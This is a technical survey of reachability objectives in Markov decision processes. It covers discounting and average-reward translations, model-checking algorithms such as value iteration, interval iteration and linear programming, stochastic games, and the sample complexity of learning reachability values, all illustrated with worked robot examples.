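The learner must solve the new problem without discounting. If it applies a second discount factor γ′, the two chances of stopping combine, and ICLR Blogposts shows that policies then rank as they would in the original problem with a discount factor of γγ′. For example, the detour is best in the robot's original task with γ = 0.99. Converting the task and then running a standard algorithm with another factor of 0.99 gives a combined factor of 0.99² = 0.9801. This is just below the threshold of 0.981, so the robot goes direct.

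The construction also replaces informative rewards with rare random events. Converting the robot's task at γ = 0.99 gives a probability of reaching the success state of 0.01 × 0.932 ≈ 0.0093 for the detour and 0.0089 for "direct". The robot would need about 430,000 runs of each route for the difference between their success rates to reach two standard errors, compared with about 230 in the original task, where it could average the discounted rewards.

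An ICLR blog post tested the conversion on Cliff Walking, a standard 48-state grid problem in which the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. Q-learning, a common algorithm that learns the values of actions, quickly reached a 100% success rate on the original rewards. Four algorithms designed for reaching goals or finding shortest paths struggled to match it on the converted problem with the same number of sampled transitions.

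The conversion did better on River Swim, where an agent must swim along a chain of states to reach a large reward but can get smaller rewards by turning back. Q-learning with the original rewards learned faster on short rivers, but a goal-reaching version of Q-learning on the converted problem did as well or better on longer ones. So although the two problems are exactly equivalent, they aren't equally easy to learn.

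### Long-run average reward

Averaging rewards over time gives the exact probability of reaching the target, without a discount factor. The agent receives 1 for every step it spends in the absorbing target and 0 elsewhere. Its long-run average reward is the limit, as N grows, of the expected average over the first N steps. Ávila and Junca (2018), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, prove that this limit equals the probability of reaching the target, P(τ < ∞), for any policy under which the agent never leaves the target.

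The expected reward at step t is the probability of being in the target at that step. Since the agent never leaves the target, this is P(τ ≤ t), which rises to P(τ < ∞) as t grows. The running average of a convergent sequence has the same limit as the sequence, so the expected average reward also converges to P(τ < ∞). For the detour, the expected average is 0.931 over the first 100 steps, 0.984 over 1,000 and 0.9894 over 10,000, and its limit is 0.99.

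The steps before arrival don't affect the limit, so the average reward, like the undiscounted sum, doesn't depend on path length. It also allows runs that never end. Ávila and Junca don't need Chatterjee and colleagues' assumption that every run ends, so their result covers a robot that can wait forever.

If the agent can leave the target after reaching it, the reward must depend on the past. Alur and colleagues use a reward machine, a reward function with a finite memory of the run. One bit of memory is enough for reachability. The machine starts in a state where the reward is 0, and when the agent enters the target, it switches permanently to a state where the reward is 1 per step. The average reward then equals the probability of reaching the target for every policy in every MDP, so this translation preserves optimality and needs no transition probabilities. A policy that is near-optimal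 for the average reward is also near-optimal for reachability, with the same loss in value.

The average-reward formulation also gives a way out of the trap of waiting. Its standard theory, which Ávila and Junca use, has two unknowns for each state. One is the average reward v(s), which satisfies the familiar equation

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

The other is a number h(s), which satisfies

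h(s) = maxₐ [r(s) − v(s) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)],

where r(s) is 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, and the maximum is over only those actions that attain the maximum in the equation for v. An optimal policy chooses actions that attain both.

Set h to 0 in the target and in the dead end. Working backwards through the corridor gives h(corridor 5) = −1 and h(corridor 1) = −5. In the start state v = 0.99, and both "wait" and "detour" attain the maximum in the equation for v. The second equation is

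h(start) = max(−0.99 + h(start), −0.99 + 0.99 × (−5)).

"Wait" cannot attain this maximum, because h(start) cannot equal itself minus 0.99. So the robot takes the detour, and h(start) = −5.94. The false solutions disappear for the same reason. If v(start) were 1, only "wait" would attain the maximum in the equation for v, and the second equation would become h(start) = −1 + h(start), which has no solution.

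The value −5.94 is −(0.99 × 6), the negative of the detour's probability of success times its length. It matches the quantity −pL in the expansion of Ayoub and colleagues because, for any reward function, the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ is approximately v + (1 − γ)h when γ is close to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this general expansion back to Blackwell's 1962 paper. In a reachability problem, v is the probability of arriving and h measures the delay.

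A reward function without memory can express reachability of an absorbing target, but not some slightly more complicated goals. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can stay where it is or drive to the station and back. If it makes the trip once and then stays put forever, its average reward is the reward for staying put, the same as if it had never made the trip. No assignment of rewards to individual transitions can distinguish the two cases, even if the designer knows all the probabilities. A reward machine that counts visits can, because it can start giving rewards after the first trip and stop after a second.

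## Reachability in probabilistic verification

Computer scientists computed undiscounted reachability probabilities to check programs that make random choices. They were doing this long before reinforcement-learning researchers asked which discount factors preserve these probabilities.

Two radios that share a channel can make collisions rare by waiting random times before sending. The protocol fixes the distribution of the waiting times, but which radio runs its next instruction first depends on the hardware. Any probability the verifier assigned to that order would be a guess, so the verifier leaves it open. Each state of the resulting MDP records what both radios have in memory, each action is a possible next move, and the target is the set of states in which a message has been lost. The highest probability of reaching the target is the probability of losing a message under the worst possible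 order of moves.

Moshe Vardi studied concurrent programs of this kind in 1985. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis, in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995), showed how to reduce a broad range of properties to reachability. Luca de Alfaro's 1997 Stanford thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, named end components and made them a standard tool.

In probabilistic verification, a policy, or rule that settles the open choices, is called a scheduler, a strategy or an adversary. The course slides *Markov decision processes* for the model-checking program PRISM use "adversary".

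| Verification | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| nondeterministic choice | choice of action |
| scheduler, strategy, adversary | policy |
| Pmax, the maximum probability of reaching T | V∗, with a reward of 1 on first reaching T |
| Pmin, the minimum probability of reaching T | the lowest value of any policy, with the same reward |
| white box | known transition probabilities |
| black box | a simulator with unknown probabilities |

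### What the graph settles

A model checker, the program that computes Pmax, first finds the states where Pmax is exactly 0 or exactly 1. This step needs no arithmetic because it depends only on which transitions are possible.

To find the states whose maximum probability of reaching the target is 0, the algorithm works backwards. It marks the target, then repeatedly marks every state with an action that can lead to a marked state, until it finds no more. The unmarked states are the dead ends.

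Finding the states with probability 1 takes more work, because a state with a route to the target may also risk a dead end on the way. The usual algorithm keeps a set R, which at first contains every state. Each pass allows only the actions whose possible outcomes all lie in R, then removes from R any state that can't reach the target using those actions. The algorithm stops when a pass removes nothing. From any state left in R, the agent can try to reach the target using only allowed actions. If it fails, it is still in R and can try again, so it reaches the target with probability 1.

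In the staircase example, the first pass removes the dead end. The second pass rules out "direct" and "detour" because both can lead to the dead end. The only action left, "wait", stays in the start state, so the start state is removed too. The third pass removes nothing, so the corridor and the target have value 1, and only the start state's value remains to be computed.

This analysis does not depend on the sizes of the probabilities. For the gate that opens with probability 0.001 at each step, the graph is enough to establish that a waiting robot gets through with probability 1. Iterating from below would take about 6,900 rounds to get within 0.001 of that answer.

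The method depends on which probabilities are exactly zero. Christ and Yannakakis (2022), in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, note that if every impossible transition had a tiny positive probability instead, every policy would reach the target with probability 1, leaving nothing to optimise. For example, a robot at the bottom of the stairs with a one-in-a-trillion chance per step of being carried to its charger counts as certain to get there eventually.

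### The linear program

For the remaining states, the optimality equation becomes a linear program, which is the problem of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities:

minimise Σₛ V(s)

subject to V(s) = 1 if s is in T,

V(s) ≥ 0 and V(s) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) for every other state s and every action a.

The inequalities amount to V ≥ FV. The earlier proof that V∗ is the least solution of V = FV uses only this inequality, so every V that satisfies the constraints is at least V∗ in every state. V∗ satisfies them too, so it is the unique minimiser.

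False solutions therefore do not affect the result. In the start state, the constraints are V ≥ 0.9, V ≥ 0.99 and, for "wait", V ≥ V, which is always true, so the minimum is 0.99.

Every linear program has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual's unknowns are the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action. Suppose it begins in the start state, and call these numbers x_direct, x_detour and x_wait. The robot can't leave the start state more often than it enters, and it enters once at the beginning and once after each wait:

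x_direct + x_detour + x_wait ≤ 1 + x_wait.

The dual maximises the expected number of arrivals, 0.9 x_direct + 0.99 x_detour. The waits cancel in the constraint, so the robot may wait any finite number of times, but waiting adds nothing to the objective. If the robot never leaves, x_direct and x_detour are both 0, so the objective is 0. The dual avoids the trap for greedy policies because its objective includes only arrivals, not future value.

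Maximum reachability can be solved in polynomial time because it can be written as a linear program. Until recently, the known bounds on the number of arithmetic operations grew with the number of digits in the input, so an MDP with very small probabilities could need more operations than another of the same shape. In November 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that removes this dependence, which solves one of the two big open problems in optimization according to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. The number of operations needed for maximum reachability is now known to be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone.

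Model checkers rarely use linear programming for reachability. Brázdil and colleagues report that it often performs worse than other methods on systems with more than a few thousand states.

Control engineers use the same linear program for systems with continuous states, where it has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. In *Approximate dynamic programming for stochastic reachability*, Kariotoglou, Summers and colleagues write V as a weighted sum of 100 bell-shaped functions and impose the constraints only at randomly sampled states and controls. Their test system moves in a plane and must enter a small square within five steps without leaving a larger one. A conventional computation on a grid took 748 minutes. With 200,000 sampled constraints, the linear program took about 9 minutes and came within 2.3% of the grid's answer. Because the solution may violate constraints that were not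 sampled, it is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true value.

### Strategy iteration

Strategy iteration, known as policy iteration in reinforcement learning, searches through policies instead of value functions. It starts with any memoryless deterministic policy and solves the linear equations for that policy's value in every state. It then switches the action in each state where another action would do better according to those values, and repeats both steps until no switch helps. Each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state and better in at least one, so no policy recurs. The algorithm therefore terminates, because a finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies.

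Suppose the robot's first policy is "always wait", with value 0. Given that value, "direct" is worth 0.9 and "detour" 0.99. The most common version of the algorithm, Ronald Howard's, switches all improvable states to their best actions simultaneously, so the robot changes to "detour". In the next round "wait" is also worth 0.99, which is no improvement, so the algorithm stops. The final policy's value solves the optimality equation, so it passes Blackwell's test. The algorithm must not switch actions on a tie. If it changed to "wait" on a tie, the value would fall back to 0 and the algorithm would keep alternating between the two policies.

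Policy iteration gives exact answers, apart from rounding, and usually needs few rounds. But Christ and Yannakakis prove that Howard's version can need exponentially many rounds even for plain reachability. They build an MDP in which a group of states, each with two actions, behaves like the digits of a binary counter, and the algorithm goes through every value of the counter before it finds the best policy.

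Small changes to the numbers make such cases disappear for the simplex method for linear programs, which is closely related to strategy iteration. For general rewards, however, Christ and Yannakakis construct an MDP with N states on which Howard's version of strategy iteration needs at least about 2 to the power N^(1/3) rounds, up to a constant in the exponent, no matter how one changes its rewards and nonzero probabilities by up to 1/N.

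### Value iteration and the stopping problem

Most model checkers, including PRISM and Storm, use value iteration by default. This is the iteration from below described earlier, starting from 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere. Each round takes little compute, and the method works on models with millions of states. It approaches V∗ but in general never reaches it, so the program needs a stopping rule.

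The obvious rule is to stop when the values barely change from one round to the next. Suppose a system stays in the same state except for a chance of 1 in 10 million per step of leaving. If it leaves, it goes to the target or to a dead end with equal probability. It is certain to leave eventually, so the true value is 0.5. After n rounds, the computed value is

0.5 × (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ).

The first round raises the value from 0 to 0.00000005. A program that stops when values change by less than one millionth would stop after this round and report a probability of about 0, but reaching 0.49 takes 39 million rounds. The remaining error is always about ten million times the last change, so one cannot judge the error from a small change without knowing this ratio.

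Stopping when the change is less than one millionth of the value helps a little. The program then runs for about 953,000 rounds and reports 0.045.

The problem can also occur in models without tiny probabilities. Take a ladder with rungs numbered 0 to 23. At each step the system tosses a fair coin. Heads takes it up a rung and tails sends it back to rung 0, except at rung 23, where heads leads to the target and tails to a dead end. The system is certain to reach rung 23, so every rung has value 0.5. The first round of value iteration gives rung 23 the value 0.5, the second gives rung 22 the value 0.25, the third gives rung 21 the value 0.125, and so on. By the twentieth round the change is below one millionth, so the program stops and returns exactly 0 for rungs 0 to 3. Getting 23 heads in a row takes about 17 million tosses on average, and both this number and the number of rounds needed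 roughly double with each extra rung.

When the target is a failure, value iteration approaches the probability of failure from below, so stopping early makes a system look safer than it is. According to Brázdil and colleagues, value iteration in popular model checkers had no sound stopping rule until about ten years before their paper. One could calculate in advance a number of rounds that suffices for every MDP of a given size, but this number is exponential and far larger than most models need.

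### Bounds from both sides

The remedy is to run a second iteration from above. The lower bound L starts at 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere, and the upper bound U starts at 0 on the dead ends and 1 elsewhere. Each round applies the same update F to both bounds. F preserves order, so L ≤ V∗ ≤ U in every round. Once U − L is at most ε, both bounds are within ε of V∗. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege found this stopping rule at about the same time as an earlier version of the paper by Brázdil and colleagues appeared. The method is called interval iteration or bounded value iteration.

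For the state that the system leaves once in 10 million steps on average, the upper bound U is 0.99999995 after the first round and the lower bound L is 0.00000005. The gap is still almost 1, so the program continues. The bounds make the answer reliable, but they don't speed up the iteration. The gap after n rounds is (1 − 10⁻⁷)ⁿ, which takes about 138 million rounds to fall to one millionth.

On MDPs with end components, the false solutions can make this rule fail too. The action "wait" keeps the upper bound of the robot's start state at 1, while the lower bound never exceeds 0.99. The gap never falls below 0.01, so a program asked for a precision of one millionth runs forever.

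Ignoring actions that lead straight back to the same state would fix this case but not the general one. Suppose the robot can also move back and forth between the start and a hall, where a lift gets it to the charger with probability 0.995 and otherwise breaks down for good. Then U(start) is at least U(hall) and U(hall) is at least U(start), so both stay at 1.

Merging the whole end component removes the loop. To find the maximal end components among the non-terminal states, the program repeats the following steps until nothing changes:

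1. It divides the states into groups within which every state can reach every other.
2. It deletes every action that might lead outside its state's group.
3. It deletes states that have no actions left, along with any action that might lead to them.

Deleting an action can split a group, so one pass may not be enough. Suppose the robot could also wait in the hall, and the only way back were a ramp on which it sometimes falls. The first pass would delete the ramp action because of the falls, and the second would put the start state and the hall in separate groups.

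With the safe way back, the start state and the hall form an end component. The program replaces them with one state that has only the exit actions direct, detour and lift. Its equation is U = max(0.9, 0.99, 0.995), so U falls to 0.995 as soon as the corridor and target values are set. If an end component has no exit actions, its merged state is a dead end with value 0. After merging, the upper and lower bounds both converge to V∗ in every finite MDP.

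Brázdil and colleagues merge end components without first building the whole model. Their algorithm samples a path, updates the bounds only on the states along it, and checks for end components in the region explored so far. Unexplored states keep the bounds 0 and 1. The algorithm can leave some regions unexplored because a region that the system enters with probability at most 10⁻⁸ under any policy can't change the start state's value by more than 10⁻⁸. On some models it reaches tight bounds after constructing a small fraction of the states. This matters because systems with more than a few million states can exhaust a computer's memory.

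### Sound and optimistic value iteration

Sound value iteration, which Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen introduced in 2018, gets an upper bound from the run's unfinished business. Take a fixed policy. Let x(s) be the probability that a run from s has reached the target within k steps, and y(s) the probability that it has reached neither the target nor a dead end. If M is the highest value among the undecided states, then

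V(s) ≤ x(s) + y(s) × M.

Suppose every y(s) is below 1. At the state where V is highest, the inequality becomes M ≤ x + yM, so M ≤ x/(1 − y). M is therefore at most the largest x(s)/(1 − y(s)) over the undecided states. By the same reasoning, the smallest ratio is a lower bound on V over these states. This also works when there are actions to choose, but the algorithm must then keep its choices consistent with the bounds.

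For the state that leaves once in 10 million steps, x is 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 1 − y is 10⁻⁷ after one round. Their ratio is 0.5, so both bounds are already exact. On the ladder, they are exact after 24 rounds, when every rung has some chance of having finished. These examples favor the method because every undecided state has the same odds. When the odds differ between states, the bounds close gradually.

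In 2020 Arnd Hartmanns and Benjamin Lucien Kaminski proposed optimistic value iteration. It runs ordinary value iteration until the changes are small, guesses an upper bound by adding ε to every value, and applies F to the guess. If no value rises, the guess satisfies the constraints of the linear program and so is a true upper bound. If some value rises, the algorithm resumes iterating and guesses again later.

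For the state that the process leaves once in 10 million steps, a guess passes this check only if it is at least 0.5. The guess after the first round is about 0.000001, which fails, and the first guess to pass comes after about 131 million rounds. Optimistic value iteration is therefore no quicker here than interval iteration. It usually does less work, because it updates one function in most rounds while interval iteration updates two. It can also work without merging. For the robot, a guess of 0.990001 at the start state passes, because "wait" returns the guess itself and no action raises it.

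*A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2023) compares linear programming, strategy iteration and the variants of value iteration on three sets of benchmark problems, using two model checkers and both rounded and exact arithmetic. It recommends optimistic value iteration as a sensible default but finds other methods preferable in specific settings. Brázdil and colleagues agree that optimistic value iteration is efficient when a program works on the whole MDP at once, but they can't use it because their sampling needs an upper bound at every stage to decide where to sample next.

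*Value Iteration with Guessing* (2025) addresses the slow convergence itself. On the ladder, suppose we fix the value of rung 0 at a guess of 0.4. This removes the cycles through rung 0, so one sweep from the top gives the other rungs the values 0.5, 0.45, 0.425 and so on. Recomputing rung 0 from these values gives slightly more than 0.4, so the guess was too low. A guess of 0.6 would give slightly less than 0.6, so it would be too high. Twenty guesses, each halving the interval, find the value to within one millionth, while plain iteration needs many millions of rounds. For Markov chains, which are MDPs without choices, the paper proves that a well-chosen set of guesses avoids the exponential number of updates that earlier variants need in the worst case.

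### From temporal logic to reachability

Verification often concerns more than whether a system reaches a target state. Linear temporal logic can express conditions on the order and repetition of events, and these conditions become reachability problems in a larger MDP.

Conditions on the order of events are the simple case. If a robot must collect a parcel and then reach its charger, we add a bit to the state to record whether it has the parcel. Each location then corresponds to two states, and the target is the charger with the bit set. In general, we translate the condition into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step, and pair each state of the MDP with each state of the automaton.

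A condition about repetition needs one more idea, because no finite part of a run can show that a robot will keep returning to a place. Suppose a hospital robot must keep visiting both ward A and ward B forever. From the entrance, it can go west without risk to a wing that contains ward A but not ward B. It can also go east to a wing that contains both, but with probability 0.1 it ends up in a dead end instead. It can move freely within either wing.

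With probability 1, every run settles in some end component and keeps visiting all of its states, so it meets the condition exactly when that end component contains both wards. Once the robot is in such an end component, it can meet the condition with probability 1, for example by choosing at random among the actions that keep it there. The highest probability of meeting the condition is therefore the highest probability of reaching such an end component, which is 0.9 here. The safe west wing has value 0.

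The same two steps work for every condition in linear temporal logic. The program finds the set of states from which success is certain, then computes the maximum probability of reaching that set. Palasamudram and colleagues credit this method to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis. They add that the set depends only on the graph, not on the transition probabilities, so an algorithm can find it in less than quadratic time.

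This also handles the car that should visit a petrol station exactly once, a goal that no reward on individual transitions can express. The automaton records whether the car has visited the station zero times, once, or more than once. Success is certain from any state where the count is one and the car can stay put forever. The car can reach such a state by driving to the station once and coming back, so the value is 1.

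The automaton makes the computation slow. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed that the running time for MDPs is polynomial in the size of the system but doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that no algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential growth in the worst case.

### Adding an opponent

In some systems, a controller makes some of the choices and an environment that may work against it makes others. A simple stochastic game models this by assigning each state to one of two players or to chance. One player maximises the probability of reaching the target and the other minimises it. As *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) points out, an MDP is the special case with one player, and a Markov chain is the case with none. Both players still have optimal memoryless deterministic policies.

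The one-player algorithms don't carry over directly to games with an opponent. In the linear program, the value at an opponent's state would have to be at most each of its options, and minimising the sum would then push it below all of them. Merging the states in a loop also fails, because their values can differ. Suppose the robot in room A can take a route that succeeds with probability 0.7 or pass into room B, where the opponent either sends it back to A or sends it down a route that succeeds with probability 0.2. The rooms form a loop, but A is worth 0.7 and B is worth 0.2. Sound algorithms for games keep such states separate and lower their upper bounds to the maximising player's best exit.

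Anne Condon studied these games around 1990, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for them has been a well-known question since. Deciding whether a game's value exceeds a threshold is in both NP and coNP, so a "yes" and a "no" each have a short proof. The proof is one player's policy, since fixing it leaves an MDP that a linear program can solve. Problems in both classes often turn out to have polynomial algorithms. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) analyses the fastest randomised method known for such games as of July 2026, which still takes more than polynomial time.

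In October 2026 OpenAI published a much faster method in a large release of mathematical results. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it among algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. The method applies to games in which each player cares about the long-run average reward. Lu, Xiao and Fang explain in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) that reachability games are a special case, with a reward of 1 per step in the absorbing target and 0 elsewhere. OpenAI's algorithm finds the states whose value is at least 0, so subtracting a threshold c from every reward lets it test whether the probability of reaching the target is at least c.

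For an input of L bits, the running time is 2 raised to a constant multiple of (log L)², which is called quasipolynomial. It eventually exceeds every polynomial but grows far more slowly than an exponential. Ignoring the constant, an input of 1,000 bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for a running time of 2ᴸ.

Lu and colleagues then gave an algorithm that runs in polynomial time when the number k of chance states is fixed. It removes chance states one at a time, replacing each with an end state of unknown value and finding the value that satisfies the state's original equation. The exponent of the running time roughly doubles with each chance state, so the bound is useful only for small k. For reachability alone, David Auger, Pierre Coucheney and Yann Strozecki had already found a randomised algorithm in 2019 whose expected running time is polynomial apart from a factor exponential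 in k.

The best general bound for simple stochastic games that Lu and colleagues cite in November 2026 is OpenAI's quasipolynomial bound, so it still appears to be open whether these games have a polynomial-time algorithm.

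## Learning reachability values from samples

Model checkers work from known transition probabilities. A reinforcement learner has only a simulator or the real system, so it must estimate the probabilities or the values from samples, and its estimates always contain some error. A small enough error in the probabilities causes only a small loss in value when the discount factor is below 1, but without discounting, even a tiny error can lead to the loss of almost all the achievable value.

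Suppose the robot's model of the staircase is exact except for one entry, which gives the robot a one-in-a-million chance, each step it waits, of being carried to its charger. In this model, waiting forever succeeds with probability 1, so a robot that plans with the model never moves, and on the real staircase it never arrives. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever has a value of only about 0.0001 in the model, so the robot takes the detour.

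Alur and colleagues call a goal robust if a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model is always nearly optimal in the true MDP. Maximizing discounted reward is robust, but eventually reaching a target, avoiding a set of states forever, and maximizing long-run average reward are not. So although translating reachability into average rewards preserves the best policies, it doesn't make the goal robust.

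### No sample size works for every MDP

A PAC guarantee gives a number of samples N after which the learner's policy is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. N may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Such guarantees are possible for discounted rewards.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, used two very small MDPs to show why reachability is different. Suppose the robot comes to a landing with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the door to the charger with a small probability p, and each pull of the other opens a trapdoor with the same probability. Otherwise, a pull does nothing. The left lever opens the door in building A, and the right lever opens it in building B. A robot that always pulls the door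 lever is certain to reach the charger eventually, and one that always pulls the trapdoor lever is certain to fall.

Until a lever does something, the robot's observations are the same in both buildings. After N pulls, the probability that nothing has happened is (1 − p)ᴺ. Any policy that the robot then chooses reaches the charger with probability at most 1/2 in at least one of the buildings, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is good enough for both. In one building or the other, the robot therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. To keep this below δ, it needs

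N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, that is 161 pulls for p = 0.01, 1,609 for p = 0.001 and 1.6 million for p = 10⁻⁶. The landing still has the same few states and two actions, so any N chosen for an MDP of this size is too low when p is small enough.

The robot could keep pulling until something happens, and it would eventually learn which lever is which. But it couldn't predict how long this would take, and if both levers were dummies it would pull forever. Discounting avoids the problem by giving almost no value to successes that take a long time. With γ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, the good lever has a value of about 0.0001, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.01 can choose either lever.

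Yang and colleagues prove that a goal in linear temporal logic has a PAC guarantee exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run meets it. "Reach the charger within six steps" satisfies this condition, but "reach the charger eventually" does not. For every goal that fails the condition, they construct a pair of MDPs, like the two buildings, in which meeting the goal amounts to reaching the target. For the other goals, they add the run's progress to the state, which leaves an ordinary reward problem with a deadline that existing algorithms can learn. In the same year, Alur and colleagues published an impossibility proof for goals of avoiding a set of states and noted that it can be adapted to reachability.

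Yang and colleagues also ran existing temporal-logic learners on the two-lever problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each p, the probability of learning a policy within 0.1 of the optimum rose from 0 towards 1 as the samples increased, but smaller values of p needed more samples. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell from the number of samples whether the learned policy is close to optimal.

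### Assuming a smallest transition probability

A guarantee becomes possible if the learner knows a positive lower bound p_min on the nonzero transition probabilities. The 2014 version of the algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues relied on this assumption, as did the algorithm by Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019).

Knowing p_min lets the learner conclude that a transition is impossible. If "wait" could take the robot out of the start state, it would do so with probability at least p_min per step, so the chance of missing this in n tries is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. In the staircase example, the smallest probability is 0.01, so after 688 waits without moving, the robot can conclude that waiting never leaves the start state, with at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. It can then merge the end component, as a model checker would.

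For the remaining actions, the learner computes upper and lower bounds on the value by bounded value iteration. It doesn't have the true probabilities, so it uses low estimates P̂, which it gets by subtracting a margin of error from the observed frequencies. These estimates add up to less than 1. The lower bound treats the missing probability as certain failure and the upper bound treats it as certain success:

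L(s, a) = Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) L(s′),

U(s, a) = Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a) U(s′) + 1 − Σₛ′ P̂(s′ | s, a).

Suppose the robot has tried "direct" 10,000 times and arrived 9,000 times. For an error probability of 1% per estimate, the margin is about 0.016. Subtracting it from the observed frequencies gives estimates of 0.884 for arriving and 0.084 for falling. The missing probability is 0.033, so the value of "direct" lies between 0.884 and 0.916.

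The learner can't check whether the stated p_min is correct for its environment, and if the value is too high, the guarantee fails without warning. For example, the gate opens with probability 0.001 at each step. If the user sets p_min to 0.01, the robot gives up after waiting 688 steps, and about half the time the gate has not opened by then. A very low value such as p_min = 10⁻⁶ is safe, but the robot would have to try each such action 6.9 million times.

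Knowing p_min also doesn't make learning fast. In the ladder example, where the system climbs on heads and returns to the bottom on tails, each outcome of a toss has probability 1/2. Reaching the top still takes about 17 million tosses on average, and a learner has to get there before it can learn what happens next.

### Assuming that successful runs are short

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, replace p_min with a limit on the length of successful runs. They define a policy's expected conditional distance as the average number of steps to the target, counting runs that never arrive as 0. For the detour, this is 0.99 × 6 = 5.94. The distance of an MDP is the lowest value among its optimal policies, so waiting before the detour doesn't increase it. This distance stays finite when some runs fail, unlike the expected cost of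 a stochastic shortest path.

Suppose this distance is at most ℓ. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of runs arrive later than step ℓ/ε, since otherwise the average would exceed ℓ. Ignoring later arrivals therefore lowers the reachability value by at most ε, and the problem becomes one of reaching the target by a deadline, which is learnable.

The algorithm first builds an approximate model. It begins at the start state and samples every action there until the estimated probabilities are accurate enough. It then looks for an unexplored state that some policy can reach with probability at least ε/(7n) within 6ℓ/ε steps, where n is the number of states. It explores that state in the same way and repeats the search until no such state is left. Finally, it computes a policy that is nearly optimal for the approximate model among policies with a distance of at most ℓ.

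Svoboda and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples is at most proportional to

n⁶ |A| ℓ³ / ε⁶,

apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial but very large. For the staircase with ℓ = 6 and ε = 0.1 it is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, before the logarithms and the constant.

They also show that some dependence on ℓ is unavoidable. In their example, the agent takes about ℓ steps to reach a state with two actions, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end. Until it gets there, the agent can only guess which action leads to the target. ℓ can be exponential in the number of states. For the 24-rung ladder, it is about 8.4 million. This is half the average time to reach the top rung, because only half of the runs go on from there to the target and the others count as 0.

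Svoboda and colleagues argue that ℓ is easier to supply than p_min because the user chooses it without assuming anything about the environment. If ℓ is below the MDP's true distance, the guarantee still holds, but it compares the learner only with policies whose distance is at most ℓ, so it can require almost nothing of the learner. In the lever problem with p = 10⁻⁶, the true distance is a million steps. With ℓ = 100, even a robot that knew the good lever could reach the charger with probability only about 0.014, by pulling it about 14,000 times and then stopping, so a learner with a tolerance of 0.02 would meet the guarantee by doing nothing.

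*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to two players, one maximising the probability of reaching the target and the other minimising it. A player can't learn if its opponent tries to win during training, because the opponent could keep play away from the states that matter. The players therefore explore together, but each runs its own algorithm and sees the current state only on its own turn.

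The main difficulty was defining the distance. Suppose the maximising player can take an action that reaches the target with probability 0.9, or pass the turn. The minimising player can then take an action that reaches the target with probability 0.8, or stall, which reaches it with probability 0.001 at each step. Stalling forever makes reaching the target certain, so the minimising player should not stall. But with a deadline of 100 steps, stalling looks best, because the probability of reaching the target is below 0.1. A useful distance must be large enough to rule out such short deadlines.

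Asadi and colleagues find the fastest of the maximising player's best replies to each strategy of the minimising player, and define the distance as the longest average time these replies take to reach the target. The distance in this example is 1,001, because the definition includes the reply to a minimising player who stalls, while several other natural definitions give at most 2 because they consider only games in which someone ends play quickly. The sample bound of Asadi and colleagues grows as the seventh power of their distance and as 1/ε¹⁰. If the user knows only p_min, the worst-case bound on the distance is (1/p_min)ⁿ for n states, so Asadi and colleagues leave better estimates to future work.

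### Learning in the limit

A learner can also aim only for convergence, without a sample size fixed in advance. Convergence means that the values of its successive policies approach the optimum with probability 1. Alur and colleagues asked in 2021 whether any algorithm could do this for every goal in linear temporal logic. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* showed in 2024 that one could. Its algorithm applies the rising discount factors described earlier to an average-reward version of the goal. The convergence proof covers MDPs in which the long-run average reward depends on where a run settles, as when some runs end in the target and others in a dead end.

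Palasamudram and colleagues object that this method's progress depends on its discount factors, which have nothing to do with the MDP, so it doesn't show when good policies will appear. The method also had no implementation. Their own 2026 method needs no rewards. It repeatedly runs the algorithm for a known p_min, with a smaller guess for p_min each time. In stage k, the guess, the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ are all 2⁻ᵏ.

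On the staircase, the guess first falls below the true smallest probability of 0.01 in stage 7, where it is 0.0078, so the PAC guarantee applies to each stage from then on. The optimal policy has value 0.99 and the best suboptimal memoryless deterministic policy has value 0.9, and the tolerance has been smaller than this gap of 0.09 since stage 4. The method returns only memoryless deterministic policies, so from stage 7 on, any returned policy within the tolerance must be optimal. The failure probabilities of these stages add up to 1/64, so with probability above 98%, every policy the robot gets from stage 7 on is optimal.

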